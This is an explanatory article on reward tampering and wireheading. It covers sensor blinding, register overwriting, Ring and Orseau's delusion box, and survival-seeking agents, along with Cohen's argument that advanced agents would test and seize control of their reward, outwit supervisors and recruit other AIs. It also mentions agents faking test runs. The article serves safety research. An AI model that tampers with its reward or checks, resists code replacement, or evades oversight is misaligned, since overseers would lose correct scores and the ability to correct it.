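# Reward tampering through hardware and faked sensor input

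## How a machine's goal is tied to a sensor or a register

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent interferes with the machinery that scores its work and so gets a high score without doing the work. It is possible because engineers must specify a goal such as "a clean floor" indirectly, as a number that should rise as the floor gets cleaner. A chain of physical parts, running from a lens to a memory cell, produces that number. An agent that can act on the world may also be able to act on those parts, by showing a sensor something false or by changing the hardware that holds the result.

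### Agents, actions and rewards

Researchers mostly describe the problem in terms of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Everything the agent interacts with is its environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, which is some information about the state of the environment, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed. Training adjusts the policy to increase the sum of rewards over time, so a trained agent may accept low rewards now to get higher ones later.

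Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe the standard model in a textbook chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. They write that the reward should tell the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". This is much of the method's appeal, because an engineer who doesn't know how to program a walking gait can reward forward motion and let the robot find the gait. But it also leaves the agent free to get a high reward in any other way, including by tampering with the scoring equipment.

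Take a robot that cleans the floor of one room. A camera on a short mast sees the whole floor from almost anywhere in the room. At every step a program counts the dirty patches in the picture, puts a minus sign in front of the count and writes the result into a memory location, the reward register. Twelve patches give −12, and a spotless floor gives 0, the best score available. (The robot is a close relative of one in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which earns reward for not seeing any mess and might therefore just close its eyes.)

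Suppose the room starts with twelve dirty patches and the robot can clean one per step. If it works without a break, its rewards are −11, −10 and so on up to 0, for a total of −66. If it instead spends its first step dropping a cloth over the lens, the program finds no dirty patches in the black picture, so every reward is 0 and the total is 0. Training uses only the total reward, and covering the lens scores 66 points higher than cleaning the room.

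### From the floor to the register

The reward process is the whole physical chain that turns the state of the room into that number. In the robot, the chain has six stages, and there is something different to alter at each one.

1. The scene: the floor, the dirt and the light falling on them. Changing the scene is the robot's job, so nobody can simply forbid it. But the robot can also put objects there whose only effect is on the camera, such as a photograph.
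2. The transducer, here the image sensor behind the lens, which turns light into an electrical signal. A cover, a glaring lamp or damage to the sensor changes the signal while the floor stays as it was.
3. The link that carries the picture to the computer, by cable or radio. Anything with access to the link could substitute a stored picture for the live one.
4. The reward computation. The counting program and its settings sit in memory, and a change to the threshold for "dirty" changes the count.
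5. The reward register, which holds −12 until something reads it. Writing 0 over it makes everything upstream irrelevant.
6. The learning update. The training algorithm reads the register and adjusts the policy, so that actions that led to better numbers than expected become more likely. Falsifying what the algorithm reads has the same effect as falsifying the register. Altering the adjustment rule is another matter, because it changes what the robot learns from a reward and leaves the reward alone.

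*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives a similar list of parts open to tampering in systems that learn their reward function from people, adding human feedback to the observation, the code and the machine register. If the robot's counting program had learned what dirt looks like from a technician's labels, the robot could also change the count by influencing the technician.

A more abstract goal is still exposed to tampering. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of board games, where even the score has to be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent with a broad enough range of actions could reach that hardware.

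### Two kinds of tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two rewards that are usually treated as one. The observed reward is the score that reaches the agent, and the intended reward is the score the designers would give if they saw the true state of the world. For the hard-working robot, both total −66. For the robot with the cloth over its lens, the observed total is 0, but the intended total is −144, or −12 for each of twelve steps.

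If s is the true state of the room, the camera and the link turn it into a picture, O(s), and the counting program turns the picture into a reward, R(O(s)). Input tampering leaves R intact but changes O, so the program receives a false picture. Reward function tampering changes R or the number R has produced, for example by overwriting the register.

O, the relation between world and picture, changes constantly even without tampering, because every turn of the robot alters which part of the floor appears in which part of the picture. Everitt and colleagues assume that the designers intend a certain range of variation, and they count a change as tampering only if it pushes O outside that range.

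Their definition of reward function tampering is similar. Designers assume certain conditions, for example that the agent leaves the source code alone and does not interfere with the feedback that corrects it. The agent tampers when it makes one of those conditions fail. In one of their small simulated worlds, a faulty reward function at first favours rocks over diamonds, and a visit to the user's square corrects it. Walking around the user to keep the faulty version counts as tampering, as does stepping on a square that flips the value of a rock from −1 to +1.

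### Sorting the hard cases

Covering the lens with the cloth is input tampering because the counting program still works as written, but the picture it receives no longer depends on the floor. A designer could prevent this particular trick by scoring a black picture at −100.

A photograph of a clean floor, taped in front of the lens, would get past that patch. This is also input tampering, though a careless definition would miss it. Everitt and colleagues point out that the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so in that sense the relation between world and observation is unchanged. But the camera's image no longer depends on the dirt, which is the feature that matters to the task. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proposes a formal test that runs into the same difficulty. It calls an action task-focused if the action affects the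 observation only through the underlying state. The test works if "state" means the condition of the floor. If "state" means the condition of everything in the room, it includes the taped photograph, and the test wrongly counts taping it there as task-focused.

Overwriting the register is reward function tampering. The picture is accurate, the program counts twelve patches, and the register reads 0 anyway.

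Sweeping the dirt under a rug is specification gaming, which means scoring well on a badly written goal through an intact reward process. The camera shows the floor as anyone would see it and the count is correct, but the designers mistakenly rewarded the absence of visible dirt when they wanted the absence of dirt. A rug blocks the light from the dirt just as a cloth over the lens does, so the two cases are similar, but only the rug is within the intended range. Furniture will always block part of a camera's view of a furnished room, and the designers accepted that when they chose a camera. A robot that parks with its mast against a bare wall is harder to classify, because turning towards a wall is ordinary movement but staying there all day is not. The definitions can't settle that case until somebody says what the designers intended.

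Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from reward tampering in one passage, but in another they call input tampering "a specific variety of gaming". Both statements can hold if gaming in the second passage means any undeserved score from a reward function whose code is intact. The narrower sense, which excludes input tampering, is more useful because gaming and tampering need different repairs. The rug case can be fixed with a better reward function that includes the weight of the dust bin as well as the count of patches. That change does not stop an agent that can write to the register. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* makes the same practical distinction between making the reward more accurate and strengthening the integrity of the software and hardware that compute it.

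Finally, suppose a prankster tapes the photograph to the lens. The observed reward is just as wrong as before, but the robot did not cause the error, so this is an attack, not tampering by the agent. For the same reason, a failing image sensor that drops half the dirty patches is a fault. Attacks and faults are still useful evidence of what kinds of interference work on a lens or a memory cell, but they cannot show that an agent could or would do the same thing. The prankster's case changes if the robot starts to dodge the technician who comes to remove the photograph, because the robot is then keeping its own measurements false.

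Wireheading is an older term, taken from experiments with electrical stimulation of the brain, and writers use it for different kinds of tampering. Africa and Ting use it for any manipulation of the measurement, which would include the cloth. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a forum post, limits it to direct interference with the signal going into the learning algorithm, such as setting the reward register, and gives sensor tampering a separate name. "Reward hacking" is broader than either definition and usually includes gaming.

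### An agent outside its own world

The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning has no obvious place for reward tampering. It models a task as a Markov decision process, in which a fixed function gives the probability of each next state and reward for every state and action. Sutton and Barto treat a robot's motors and sensors as part of the environment, along with the computation of its reward, which "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily" because it defines the task. This is a sensible rule for setting up a problem, but it doesn't guarantee that the cleaning robot is unable to change its reward, since the register is on a chip inside the body that the robot controls.

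*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "secure feedback assumption" for the assumption that the reward an agent observes always matches the true reward. Simulators normally build in this assumption by sending the reward through a channel that the agent's actions cannot affect. An agent trained in such a simulator never has the opportunity to tamper with its reward, so its good behaviour there is not evidence of what it would do if it could tamper.

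A standard Markov decision process can include the register in the state and let some actions change it. Overwriting the register is then one more action that leads to high reward, so the optimal policy takes it, and nothing in the model marks this as a failure. Everitt and colleagues conclude that nobody can identify reward function tampering within such a model, because the idea depends on someone marking part of the environment as the reward function and stating the conditions it should satisfy. Representing tampering therefore requires a second number, the intended reward, to compare with the reward the register produces.

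In Kumar and colleagues' setup, the designers keep a true reward function for evaluation, while the agent learns from feedback that passes through a corruption function, whose effect depends on the state of the world. Their simulator represents the register as two blocks in the same three-dimensional space as the apples the agent is supposed to collect. The reward is the distance between the blocks along one axis. One block moves with each new score, so if the agent pushes it, the error lasts only until the next score arrives. Pushing the other block, the base, three units in the right direction makes every later reading three too high, because the system still places the moving block relative to the base's original position.

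Theoretical models of agents can also separate the agent from its world, as the simulators do. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, a "Cartesian dualist" because it acts on its environment from outside and nothing that happens there can overwrite its policy. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare such an agent to someone playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. A real machine is part of its environment and made of the same stuff. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) formally modeled this situation, with the environment computing the agent and able to rewrite its code and memory. They warn that an agent unaware that its memory can be changed from outside may behave very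 riskily.

A model that places the agent outside its environment can represent some kinds of tampering but not others. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* notes that an agent must be part of its environment to change its reward function or set the register. Input tampering requires only a reward function with an incomplete view of the world, which a designer can include in a conventional model.

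### When there is a register at all

A reward register may exist only during training. In the factory, the training algorithm reads the register and adjusts the cleaning robot's policy. The robot shipped to the customer may contain only the finished policy, which turns pictures into motor commands without using a reward. That robot has no register to overwrite, but if it learned to cover its lens during training, it would still do so. A robot that keeps learning in the customer's house does have a register in use. Everitt and colleagues analyze this online setting, where the agent acts in the same environment that computes its reward. They expect many of their results to apply to agents that learn in one place and work in another, but they don't work out the details.

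Training an agent in a separate place does not guarantee that it is kept away from the reward process, however. Language-model agents often train by running commands on a computer, and the reward depends on a test run or a report produced in that same environment, so these agents have the easiest access to the scoring equipment during training. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) describes how such an agent can edit, wrap or fake the test run, or report a check that never took place.

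## The delusion box and the agents that would use it

The cleaning robot scores 66 points more by covering its lens than by cleaning, but that result is for one machine with one goal. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) treated the problem more generally. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before they reach it, and asked which goals would lead an agent to use it. They compared four idealized agents that differ only in what they maximize, and concluded that three of them would use the box, including the ordinary reward-maximizer of reinforcement learning.

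### How the box works

Ring and Orseau divide the world into an inner environment, which contains everything the designers care about, and the box, which sits between that environment and the agent. At each step the inner environment produces a true observation, e. The box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives o = d(e).

Each of the agent's actions has two parts, a program d for the box to run and an ordinary act such as turning a wheel. At the start d passes everything through unchanged, and the agent has to discover by experiment that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to assign the box whatever probability their argument requires, and that nothing in the inner environment can access the program inside the box.

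The delusion box stands for any shortcut between an agent and its inputs. One of Ring and Orseau's examples is an agent "reprogramming the hardware that metes out its reward". The box can therefore represent input tampering, if it changes a picture, or reward function tampering, if it changes a reward that has already been computed. Everitt and colleagues class it as input tampering only, because in their version the agent builds the box around both itself and its reward function.

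### How the agents choose

Each of the four agents is a variant of AIXI, the ideal learner that acts on its world from outside. AIXI starts with a huge collection of computer programs, each a guess at how the world works, and gives each one a prior weight. As it acts and observes, it throws out the programs that would have produced different observations. It then bases its predictions on the remaining programs, in proportion to their weights. A program of n bits gets the weight 2^−n, so simpler worlds count for more. Bill Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that the arguments about the box work for any prior.

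Two formulas turn the predictions into decisions. Let h be the history so far, ha be h followed by action a, and hao be ha followed by observation o.

- v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao), summed over every possible observation o
- v(h) = w · u(h) + max v(ha), taking the best possible action a

The value of an action, v(ha), is the average value of the histories that could follow it, weighted by the probability ρ of each observation. The value of a history, v(h), is its utility u(h), multiplied by a weight w that depends on how far ahead the history lies, plus the value of the best next action. Each formula uses the other, so the agent works through every possible future up to its horizon and takes the action with the highest value.

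In both formulas, utility depends on the history the agent received, which contains d(e) instead of the true observation e. A faked observation therefore counts as much as a genuine one.

### The reward-seeker

Each observation the reward-seeking agent receives contains information about the world and a reward between 0 and 1. Its utility u(h) is the latest reward. The weight w is 1 for the next m steps and 0 after that, so the agent maximizes its total reward over m steps. If it has a box, it can program d to leave the information unchanged and replace the reward with 1, the maximum.

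An agent that knows it has a box will obviously do this. An agent that isn't sure has to weigh the chance of failure. Let P(DB) be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward per step it could earn honestly in a world with a box. Trying the box yields 1 per step if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't, so it is worth at least P(DB). Honest work yields r̄ if the box exists and at best 1 if it doesn't, so it is worth at most P(DB) · r̄ + 1 − P(DB). The box is sure to be the better choice once

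P(DB) > 1 − P(DB) · (1 − r̄), which rearranges to P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that earns no reward without the box (r̄ = 0) will use it once it thinks the probability that the box works is above 0.5. This threshold rises to 0.67 at r̄ = 0.5 and 0.91 at r̄ = 0.9, because an agent that already earns more reward has less to gain. At r̄ = 0.9, the box adds only 0.1 per step, while a failed attempt could lose the agent as much as 1 per step. An agent that already earned the maximum reward would have no reason to use the box.

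The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the agent uses the box no later than this point and perhaps much earlier. Two assumptions in the derivation favor the honest agent. The first is that it gets a perfect score in every world without a box. The second is that an agent whose attempt fails earns nothing for the rest of its horizon, though a real agent could see that its reward hadn't changed and go back to work.

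Suppose instead that honest work yields a reward of r̄ per step in every world, and that a failed attempt uses up one step out of a horizon of 100. At r̄ = 0.9, the total reward is 90 for honest work, 100 for a successful attempt and 89.1 for a failed one. The agent risks 0.9 to gain 10, so it should try the box if the probability of success is above about 8%.

| Average honest reward r̄ | Ring and Orseau's bound on P(DB) | Threshold if a failed attempt costs one step in 100 |
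|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | any probability above 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.08 |

In Ring and Orseau's setting, the exact threshold mostly affects when the agent starts to use the box. Hibbard notes in restating the argument that exploring a world that contains a box can push P(DB) arbitrarily close to 1, which is enough to pass the threshold for any r̄ below 1.

### The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker

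The problem remains even without a reward. The goal-seeking agent has a utility of 1 at the moment it reaches its goal, which it can do only once, and 0 at every other time. Its weight w halves with each step, so it prefers to reach the goal quickly. But its utility u is a function of its observations, so it reaches its goal when its observations match the goal.

Suppose the goal is three clean pictures of the floor in a row, which take ten actions to get honestly but only three steps to fake with the box. Faking is worth at least P(DB) · 2^−3, or an eighth of P(DB), and honest work is worth at most 2^−10, or 1/1024. The agent will therefore fake the pictures once P(DB) exceeds 2^−7, or about 0.8%. In general, the threshold is 2^(f − h), where f is the number of faked observations and h is the number of honest actions.

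That threshold is so low mostly because the agent is extremely impatient. If w shrank by 1% per step instead of by half, saving the same seven steps would give a threshold of 0.99^7, or about 93%. A patient goal-seeker with a reliable honest route has little reason to gamble on a box that may not exist, though it still has a reason to use one it has found.

The prediction-seeking agent has a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent would use the delusion box because it can learn that it has one after far fewer errors than it needs to learn the rest of its world. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining prior weight, so a learner in a world with prior weight ρ makes roughly −log₂ ρ errors. A complicated world may have a weight of 2^−1000, which means about a thousand errors. The worlds that contain a delusion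 box have a greater combined weight than any one of them. If that combined weight is 2^−10, the agent needs only about ten errors to become convinced that it has a box. It then programs the box to output something perfectly predictable, such as an endless string of zeros, and never makes another mistake.

### The knowledge-seeker

The fourth agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. Its utility is u(h) = −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the programs still consistent with its history h, so it does best when its observations surprise it. It counts this utility only once, m steps into the future.

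A box does not help with this. The agent wrote the program in the box, so it knows in advance what a faked observation will be, and that observation would be the same in every world that contains a box. With the numbers above, faking observations can never bring the remaining weight below 2^−10, while looking at the inner environment can bring it down towards 2^−1000. Ring and Orseau therefore argue that this agent will not *consistently* use the box, though it might still try it. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

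That recommendation looks worse now, partly because noise can distract the agent. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that in worlds with randomness, an agent that seeks unpredictable observations gets distracted by noise instead of working out which world it is in. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a browser-based simulator of AIXI-like agents, demonstrates this with a tile that produces random observations next to the agent's starting position. Two agents of this kind stop at the tile and watch it indefinitely.

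Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, had already designed a repair. Their agent maximizes the expected change in its own beliefs, and pure noise changes nothing. In the simulator it ignores the noisy tile. In a maze with a single unreliable reward dispenser, it explored 98.8% of the area in 200 steps, on average, against 86.9% and 72.7% for the two noise-prone agents. (Some of the weakest agent's deficit probably came from a planning algorithm that handles unbounded utilities poorly.)

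Ring and Orseau's d is an ordinary program with predictable output. If the program could draw on true randomness, the box would become a noisy tile that the agent could switch on anywhere, and their original knowledge-seeker would have a reason to use it.

A more basic objection, from Hibbard, is that the knowledge-seeker's utility function is very specialized, while designers need one that works for many kinds of task. A knowledge-seeking cleaning robot, for example, would study the dirt but have no reason to remove it.

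### What it costs an agent to blind itself

The reward-seeker has an advantage over the other agents that use the box. It needs to fake only one number, so the rest of its input still shows the world as it is. Ring and Orseau compare this to drug use, except that the agent can still reason and take in information. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace the observations themselves, because their utility depends on them, so they can no longer observe the real world.

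*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) shows the same difference in causal diagrams. If the environment supplies the reward directly, changing the rest of the observation doesn't affect the reward, so the agent has no motive to change it. If a reward function computes the reward from the observation, as in most real machines with a camera, the observation causally affects the reward, which gives the agent a motive to change what it observes.

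Whether blindness deters the agent depends on what it still needs to see. A robot that uses one camera for both steering and scoring can't see the room when it covers the lens, which matters if it has to find its charger to keep running. Everitt and colleagues conclude that sharing an observation between the agent and the reward function somewhat weakens the motive to tamper, and that giving them separate observations strengthens it. If a second camera on the ceiling were used for scoring, the robot could cover that one and steer as well as before. A designer might mount the scoring camera there to keep it out of the robot's reach, and this could well be the right choice, but it removes a reason not to tamper and relies instead on the robot being unable to get to the camera.

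A shared sensor doesn't remove the motive, though. In one of Everitt and colleagues' small grid worlds, the agent sees only four tiles at a time and earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. By stepping on a special tile it can add a false diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to part of a lens. The highest score comes from adding four false diamonds, one for each visible tile, and then walking to the goal area. The agent has to make that walk without seeing what is really in front of it, and it is still the best plan. (A fifth false diamond clears them all away, so the agent has to know when to stop.)

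### Agents that can lose their code

So far the agents have been immortal. Nothing could switch them off, so they could stay deluded forever. The second half of Ring and Orseau's paper puts the agent's code into the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. Each action now has a third part, the code the agent proposes to run next, and each observation includes the code that will actually run. An infinitely fast computer outside the world runs that code.

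For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility at each step is 1 if its code matches the original and 0 otherwise. Such an agent gains from learning about threats, but they argue that in some worlds it will stop exploring. Suppose that pressing a button deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it will never press the button again, so it won't find out if the button later becomes harmless.

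They then take a simple case of the reward-seeker, in which its code is either intact or replaced by a "simpleton" that repeats the same action forever and sets the box to output a reward of 0. While the code is intact, the best policy sets the box to output 1. The agent's total reward is therefore the number of steps its code survives, which is also the survival agent's total utility. If somebody overwrites the code after 30 steps out of 100, both agents end up with 30. Since the two totals are equal for every plan, the agents make the same choices.

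The original task is no longer part of this calculation, so a reward-seeking robot in this position would gain nothing from cleaning. It would gain from noticing a technician who was about to reinstall its software, and it can notice because it faked only the reward and kept its view of the room. Ring and Orseau think that, more generally, a real-world reward-seeker with access to a box would behave like a survival agent under reasonable circumstances.

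However, the equivalence depends on what the replacement code does, because the reward-seeker protects its own code only as far as its supply of reward depends on that code. The simpleton cuts the reward to 0. If the replacement kept the box at 1 instead, the reward-seeker would lose nothing by being overwritten, while the survival agent would lose everything.

The other agents fit the pattern less neatly. A mortal goal-seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box for long enough to satisfy its goal, or it might pursue the goal honestly if that isn't too dangerous. The prediction-seeker has the same reason to survive as the reward-seeker, because its predictions will start to fail if its replacement lets in unaltered input from the complicated outside world. But it faces a harder choice, because it can't see threats while it uses the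 box, and looking out for them means making prediction errors.

The knowledge-seeker also has to stay intact to keep choosing its actions intelligently, but Ring and Orseau argue that it can't be reduced to a survival agent. They use the example of a similar agent that has a utility of 1 whenever an observation surprises it. This agent has to survive, since it can't be surprised once deleted, but it also has to seek out things to observe because it wouldn't be surprised sitting in a quiet corner.

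### How far the argument reaches

No computer can run these agents. Ring and Orseau use them because only an uncomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, which makes it useful for reasoning about the limits of computable ones. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes a later variant, reflective AIXI, that an algorithm can approximate, but there is still no limit on the computation it uses.

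Some much weaker agents do behave as the theory predicts. In another of the *AIXIjs* demonstrations, one tile in a grid replaces the reward in every later observation with the largest number the software can safely handle, about 10^16. Majha and colleagues added tiles that changed the reward function or the observations, on grids from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20. Their agents sometimes missed these shortcuts, but took them consistently when the planner looked far enough ahead. This is fairly weak evidence, because the agents knew the grid's layout from the start, except for the location of the ordinary reward. The runs tested whether an agent can plan a route to a known shortcut, not whether it would discover one.

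Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to believe in the delusion box, but even an ideal learner can fail to explore. In one *AIXIjs* run, an agent starts with a strong belief that the neighboring squares are traps where it would lose 5 points per step forever. It loses only 1 point per step by waiting in its corner, so it waits and never learns that there are no traps. An agent with a similar belief about the first step towards a delusion box would never find the box.

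Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. Hibbard says the arguments about the box are written formally but "are not complete proofs". The knowledge-seeker's avoidance of the box and the survival equivalence, two of the most interesting results, apply to agents that already know exactly how their world works. Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to end up behaving the same way, but they don't prove it.

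The box also takes no time or energy, and nobody in the inner environment can interfere with it. If upkeep reduced the box's reward from 1 to 1 − c per step, the reward-seeker's threshold would become 1/(2 − r̄ − c). With c = 0.1 and r̄ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.71, slightly higher than the 0.67 without upkeep. With c = 0.1 and r̄ = 0.9, it is exactly 1, because the box then gives no more reward per step than acting without it.

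Real tampering could be much harder than using the delusion box. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) suggests that stable wireheading "could plausibly require asserting control over all existing infrastructure", since people would otherwise stop it. That difficulty would deter a weak agent, but an agent strong enough to take control would harm everyone else by doing so. The delusion box leaves out most of this danger because an agent can use it without taking control of anything else.

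Perhaps the largest assumption is in u(h), which Ring and Orseau use to define the reward-seeker as an agent that maximizes the reward it receives. *AIXIjs* calls wireheading "almost by definition" the most rational thing for such an agent to do. But an agent trained with rewards doesn't have to fit that definition.

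## Whether an agent would come to value the signal itself

What an agent ends up wanting depends on how the rewards it receives in training change it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would discover by experiment that its reward follows the signal, regardless of what the signal was meant to report, and would then take control of the signal. The main objection comes from Alex Turner, who thinks reward shapes what an agent wants without becoming the thing it wants.

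### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

The argument starts with a magic box whose screen always accurately shows how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. Because the number is always right, any remaining problem cannot come from a badly written goal. To get the number into a computer, the designers point a camera at the screen. A program reads the digits in the image and passes the number to the agent as its reward.

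To choose its actions well, the agent needs some idea of where the reward comes from, and two hypotheses fit its past data equally well. The box hypothesis is that the reward is the number the box displays, and the camera hypothesis is that it is the number the camera sees. Cohen calls these the distal and the proximal model, because the camera is closer to the agent's own computation. Nothing has ever come between the camera and the screen, so the two numbers have always been equal.

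The agent can test the two hypotheses with a sheet of paper. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent holds a sheet with a 1 on it in front of the lens. The reward will be 0.6 if the box hypothesis is right and 1 if the camera hypothesis is right. The program reads the paper and the agent receives 1, which refutes the box hypothesis. An agent that maximizes reward will now try to control what the camera sees.

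The experiment could not have come out the other way, because when the agent interferes with any link in the chain, it refutes every hypothesis about the links further out. If it later splices the camera's cable, the camera hypothesis will fail too, and a hypothesis about the cable will replace it. But the agent can always suppose that its designers wanted the reward itself to be sent, and, as Cohen and colleagues put it, "no observation can refute that".

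The argument covers any agent that learns about its goal from observations. Some systems, for example, infer people's goals from recordings of their actions and then pursue the same goals. The recorded actions made the people better off, but they also caused records of human-like actions to appear in the system's memory. A system that took the second result to be the goal would try to keep such records appearing there.

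### The six assumptions

Michael Cohen, the paper's lead author, went through its assumptions in an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Four of them imply that the agent would try the sheet of paper, and adding two more implies that the result would be dangerous.

1. An advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, and has to use the first few rounds of each game to work out what earns points. One objection is that a trained policy could do very well out of habit. Cohen accepts this for narrow tasks, but not for work in which the agent has to learn as it goes what it should be achieving.
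2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, so it recognizes when information is worth paying for. Cohen himself has designed an agent that breaks this assumption. It judges each plan by the worst result that any of its plausible models predicts, and asks a human mentor to act when every option looks bad, so it tends to avoid untried actions. His reply is that someone would have to build such an agent on purpose, while ordinary progress in reinforcement learning is likely to produce rational planners.
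3. The agent does not start out thinking the box hypothesis far more likely than the camera hypothesis. Chess is a counterexample, which Cohen raises himself. "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a theory about a planet with a computer on it that simulates chess games and scores them, so a chess program would never bother with the second idea. But an agent that does general work has to understand computers and cameras anyway, and for that agent the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.
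4. The test is cheap. For the chess program it isn't, because a program that can only move pieces has hardly any way to experiment on its own scoring. Cohen expects a brilliant agent with many possible actions to find an inexpensive test.
5. Some course of action would give the agent lasting control of its reward, even against human opposition. One of the podcast's hosts objected that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agrees that it is hard, but thinks that a rich enough set of actions probably contains a way. Designers could try to make it impossible, for instance by sealing the agent in a room with its operator, letting it only display text, and ending its task before the door opens.
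6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less advanced one in any contest that it is possible to win. People might hope to have capable AI systems on their own side. Cohen replies that those systems would also want control of their rewards, so the advanced agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them and they would have no reason to refuse. This reply works only for guards that plan far ahead. A guard that cares about the next hour's reward gains nothing from a promise about the next million years.

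### What the test is worth

The third and fourth assumptions depend on numbers. Take an agent with 1,000 steps ahead of it that earns 0.6 per step by honest work and could earn 1 per step by showing the camera a sheet of paper. The test uses up one step, so it costs 0.6. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent then gains 0.4 in each of the other 999 steps, or 399.6 in total. If p is the probability it gives to the camera hypothesis, the test pays when

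p × 399.6 > 0.6, or p > 0.0015.

An agent that is 99.8% sure of the box hypothesis should therefore still pick up the paper. Cohen makes the same point without the arithmetic in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that wireheading is worth trying "just in case" if the agent gives up little by testing it and the horizon is long.

The threshold falls as the horizon grows. The last column of the table gives the number of extra bits that would make the camera hypothesis too unlikely to test. It uses the prior from Ring and Orseau's agents, in which each extra bit in a hypothesis halves its weight.

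| Steps ahead | Test pays if p is above | Extra bits needed to deter the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | never pays | 0 |
| 10 | 17% | 3 |
| 100 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 1,000 | 0.15% | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015% | 20 |

Ten bits is not much, since computers usually use eight to store a single letter. But doubling the horizon adds only about one bit, so a camera hypothesis 50 bits longer than its rival would deter an agent with a quadrillion steps ahead of it. The third assumption is therefore the one to attack, and a host of Hear This Idea suggested how. During training, people could hold up sheets of paper themselves and press a button to tell the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the agent could switch to a slightly longer hypothesis, that reward is what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. He thought that enough complications of this kind might make the agent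 stop considering the camera hypothesis, and said he would like to see people study this.

The calculation also assumes that a failed test uses up only one step. If operators might catch the agent with the paper and switch it off, it also risks losing almost 600 points of honest reward. A 1% chance of being caught and switched off raises the threshold from 0.15% to about 1.7%, and a 10% chance raises it to 17%. At 40%, the test is never worthwhile, even for an agent that is certain of the camera hypothesis. So ordinary supervision is a strong deterrent as long as it works.

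### Turner's objection

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. Turner thinks the many people who expected smart trained agents to be reward optimizers had mistaken reward, a cause of learning, for the agent's goal.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press triggers an update that strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognizing trash and closing the gripper. Turner says that reward "chisels" these habits into the network. Because the robot is handling trash when the updates come, they strengthen computations about trash rather than about the button.

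Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. It can predict that if it pressed the button itself, it would become more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to pick up trash. A robot that wants the trash put away has a reason not to press it. Similarly, Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading because they care about things like their dogs and can foresee that they would stop caring.

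He also answers two arguments that training must produce reward optimizers. One relies on theorems that certain learning algorithms always converge on the policy with the highest reward. The conditions for those theorems don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. The other argument is that training selects for agents that get high reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet most people don't aim for it. He adds that if the rewarded goal is always the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for agents that seek red things.

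Cohen answered both points about selection when he was asked about Turner's view on Hear This Idea. He said that evolution is slow and can only test a change on real bodies. A learning algorithm with a model of the world can also train a policy on imagined situations, whereas evolution had no way to prepare people for sperm banks. Cohen also doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any human without trying to.

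In the red object example, Cohen and Turner agree that training can't separate goals that always coincide in training. Cohen infers that a rational agent would run a test to find out what its reward stands for. Turner's robot has no reason to, because it wants the trash put away and isn't wondering about its reward. Some of the disagreement is verbal, since Cohen would describe such a robot as convinced that reward comes from putting trash away. They still disagree about whether training settles the agent's goal or leaves it open.

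Whether an agent would come to value the signal itself probably depends on its job. A trash robot can manage with a closed goal because it does the same thing every day. An assistant that has to learn what its user wants from the user's remarks can't, because it must treat some observation as evidence about its goal. Cohen's example is an assistant that works to hear "perfect, that's great" and realizes that it could tamper with what the microphone picks up. This result is weaker than the argument about the box because it doesn't require the agent to care about a register it may never have encountered, but the behavior is still input tampering.

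### Agents that plan with a model of reward

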